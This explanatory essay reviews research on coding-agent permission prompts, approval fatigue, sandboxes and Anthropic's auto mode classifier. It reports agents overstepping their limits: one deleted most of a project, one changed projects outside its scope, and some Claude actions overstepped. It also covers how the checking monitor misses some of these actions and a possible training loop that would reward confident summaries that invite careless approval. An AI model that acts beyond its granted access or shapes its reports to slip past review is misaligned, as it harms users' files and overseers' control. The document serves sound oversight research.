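When Anthropic introduced those checks in March 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that one ordinary task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of permission prompts.

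*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) reproduces a permission prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex asked permission to run a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error message if it did not, made the replacement and searched the file for the old and new words. One answer the user could choose was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". `sed -i` edits a file in place, so that answer would let Codex edit other files the same way without asking. Permission for only this exact script would be safer but useless, because Codex will probably never write the same script again.

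Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and that current systems have no principled way to narrow them again. A user may forget what she allowed months earlier. She may also have allowed more than she realised. For example, a rule that permits Python commands lets the agent do almost anything, including deleting files or sending them over the internet.

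In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

### Reports of damaged files

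Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as deleted projects and leaked passwords. The rest covered demonstrated attacks or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. In the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

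The researchers judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, a setting often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. Some reports had both problems. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its delete protection to let it clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

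These figures cannot show how risky automatic approval is, because people post about disasters, not about the bad commands they refused or the unsupervised sessions that went well. The 80 cases also don't show that fatigue made people stop reviewing, since some users may have switched the prompts off on their first day. Zhong and colleagues think people switch them off to avoid answering hundreds per session, which is plausible, but public reports are a poor source for motives. They also found mistakes by the AI model in 168 reports and weaknesses in the surrounding software in 218, which means many cases had several causes.

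### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

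About 77% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This is sensible, but it works only if users can recognise a risky request at a glance. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file it runs can contain any code.

The volunteers described their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. They also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because the user may have approved everything to meet a deadline.

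### Anthropic's usage figures

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. It also reported that 62% of users had either bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. All of these figures come from Anthropic itself.

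Experienced users let the agent do more without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share grew with experience. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to the Greek Courier (2026), which republished the study.

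Experienced users may switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But more interruptions do not prove closer supervision, because a user who gets no prompts can object only by interrupting. Anthropic also cautions that everyone began with manual approval as the default. Some users may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start but taken a while to change the setting.

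### What a 97% approval rate can mean

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a user catches harmful requests. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but will probably stop only one of the harmful ones.

A high approval rate may mean that the agent proposes good actions, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It may also reflect habit, fatigue or prompts too obscure to judge. Users reject plans 39% of the time, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that they approve commands reflexively. The rejections do show that users don't approve everything. But people often reject a plan because they want a different design, and the agent's plans may be wrong more often than its commands.

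Changes in the rate are equally ambiguous, as they were for the pharmacists whose hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If a new setting removes harmless requests that a user always approved, her approval rate will fall even if she is no more careful than before.

Besides planting known errors, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes checking whether a reviewer spends longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, and whether she asks for more information when more is at stake. The explanations for a high approval rate predict different results:

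| Why she approves | Response to a planted dangerous command | Time spent on complicated prompts | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposals are good | Refuses it | Longer than on simple ones | Fewer prompts, to save her time |
| Habit | Approves it, even early in the day | Same as on simple ones | A prompt that looks different or needs more than a click |
| Fatigue | Refuses it early, approves it late | Falls during the session | Breaks and fewer prompts |
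| The prompts are obscure | Approves it unless the prompt spells out the effect | Possibly long, with no better decisions | A plain description of what the action will do |

An employer could use the records from such monitoring to judge staff, and a reviewer who knows that software is timing her can leave a prompt open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game, provided that she cannot tell them from real ones.

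### A planted command

In one such test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped only six that the check had allowed.

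The decline during the session fits fatigue or habituation, but neither can be the main reason for the poor result, because the testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work, or been less careful than they would be at their jobs because they had no code of their own to lose. The decline is also hard to interpret unless Anthropic randomly varied how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more careless testers.

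The result is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on approval prompts for safety, because people protecting their own work would miss more than half of the dangerous commands even if they were three times as attentive.

No controlled experiment seems to have measured how false alarms from AI agents affect users. Anthropic's test comes closest, but Anthropic does not report varying the share of false alarms, so the test cannot separate the cry-wolf effect from habituation. A suitable experiment would show two groups the same number of prompts labelled "risky", with the label correct half the time for one group and one time in 20 for the other. Both groups would then see the same dangerous command. The prompts would need the label because an ordinary approval prompt does not claim that the action is dangerous, so a prompt for a harmless action is not strictly a false alarm, though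 a user may come to treat it as one.

### Sandboxes

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between approving many actions by hand and trusting an automated review they cannot inspect. A sandbox can also reduce prompts by letting the agent work freely within limits that the operating system enforces.

In Claude Code's version, commands can change files in the current project and contact approved internet addresses without the user's approval. The user sees a prompt only when a command tries to go beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. At that rate, a user who had answered 100 prompts a day would answer 16.

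The user no longer sees what the agent does inside the sandbox, where it can still delete her project. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that an agent with network access can also leak any data it can read. Anthropic describes the reduction in prompts as safe but gives no figures on harm, and it does not say whether people read the remaining 16% of prompts more carefully.

A sandbox with poorly chosen limits can also cause prompts. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of limits that blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, or left valuable files exposed. When the sandbox blocks a command, some agents offer to run it again outside the sandbox, and users who see that offer repeatedly may turn the sandbox off.

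### Approving a plan or the finished work

An agent can also describe its whole plan, get approval and then carry out the steps without asking again. The user then makes one decision in plain language instead of dozens about commands. Judging by the 39% rejection rate, she also seems more likely to object if she dislikes what she reads.

A user who approves only a plan does not see where the agent departs from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who asked an agent to change one project and gave it access to the whole workspace. The agent changed other projects too. There is little evidence on whether approving plans leads to more or less harm than approving steps. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which 48 participants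 preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, but this preference does not show which approach causes less harm.

Zhong and colleagues would have users review an agent's work at the end. Their experimental system, YoloFS, holds every change to the user's files in a temporary store until she accepts it. It shows the agent what each command changed, so the agent can undo its own mistakes. The user then reviews the actual changes rather than a script that might cause them. She still gets a prompt before the agent reads certain files, because nobody can undo a password leak.

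They tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it thought the changes were normal. In one of these, a script copied the program's source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder. The deletion still needed the user's approval, so she could have refused it. But the experiment had no human reviewers, and a tired user might accept a long list of changes as readily as she accepts a prompt.

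Another idea is to let users write standing rules before the work begins. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who wrote rules blocked fewer actions that went too far than people who approved each action or left the review to an AI model. They had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

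### Automated screening by risk

Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, asks the user only as a last resort. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without any check. A second AI model examines riskier actions, such as shell commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one blocked. If the second pass also blocks the action, Claude Code has to look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

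On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share after the second pass could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) has not clearly agreed to the agent overwriting the code's history. Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement on having no checks, but advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

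The user never sees the actions that the checking model allows, including those it allows by mistake, so she has to trust its judgment. Anthropic offers some evidence that auto mode does less harm than manual approval. It had an AI model grade the damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

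However, users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be harmful. A slightly higher share of all auto mode sessions would then be harmful, despite the lower percentage among flagged sessions. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of harmful sessions per 100,000 in each mode, or better, by assigning the mode at random.

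### Whether supervising an agent makes people worse at it

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that rest will not fix the problem. They build on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when it fails. A developer who lets an agent write her code for a year may become worse at spotting its mistakes.

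They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI models partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training may reward such summaries, which make careless approval even easier. This could happen without anyone intending it, but it is a prediction they have not shown to occur in a deployed agent.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and her colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for users to assess, while an agent takes actions that users must follow and authorise as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their evidence of declining skills comes mostly from other kinds of automation, self-reports and studies of tasks such as essay writing, not from months-long studies of people supervising agents.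 The survey and usage data could support either side. A third of practitioners say they have become less careful, but experienced users interrupt agents more often.

Others expect better explanations and activity logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and her colleagues partly agree, but point out that reading an explanation takes attention the user has run out of. Salerno and colleagues' survey supports their point. About 58% of respondents wanted permanent logs, but 42% admitted that they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

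A third objection is that agents will become so good at doing what people want that nobody will need to supervise them. Nobody has shown this yet, and training a model on tired people's approvals could lead it away from what those people want.

Auto mode is based on the more modest hope that another AI model can do most of the reviewing. Wang and colleagues doubt that a model can replace human reviewers. Of the 21 agent systems they counted in use as of April 2026, none relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intentions. They took this as a sign that developers had learned to prefer human decisions. Anthropic weakened that argument in August, when it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

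Their stronger argument is that a user's instructions often leave out what a reviewer needs to know. If a user writes "clean up the PR" without considering whether to overwrite the code's history, even a better model cannot find her decision in the message, because she has not made one. The agent can leave the history alone or ask her.
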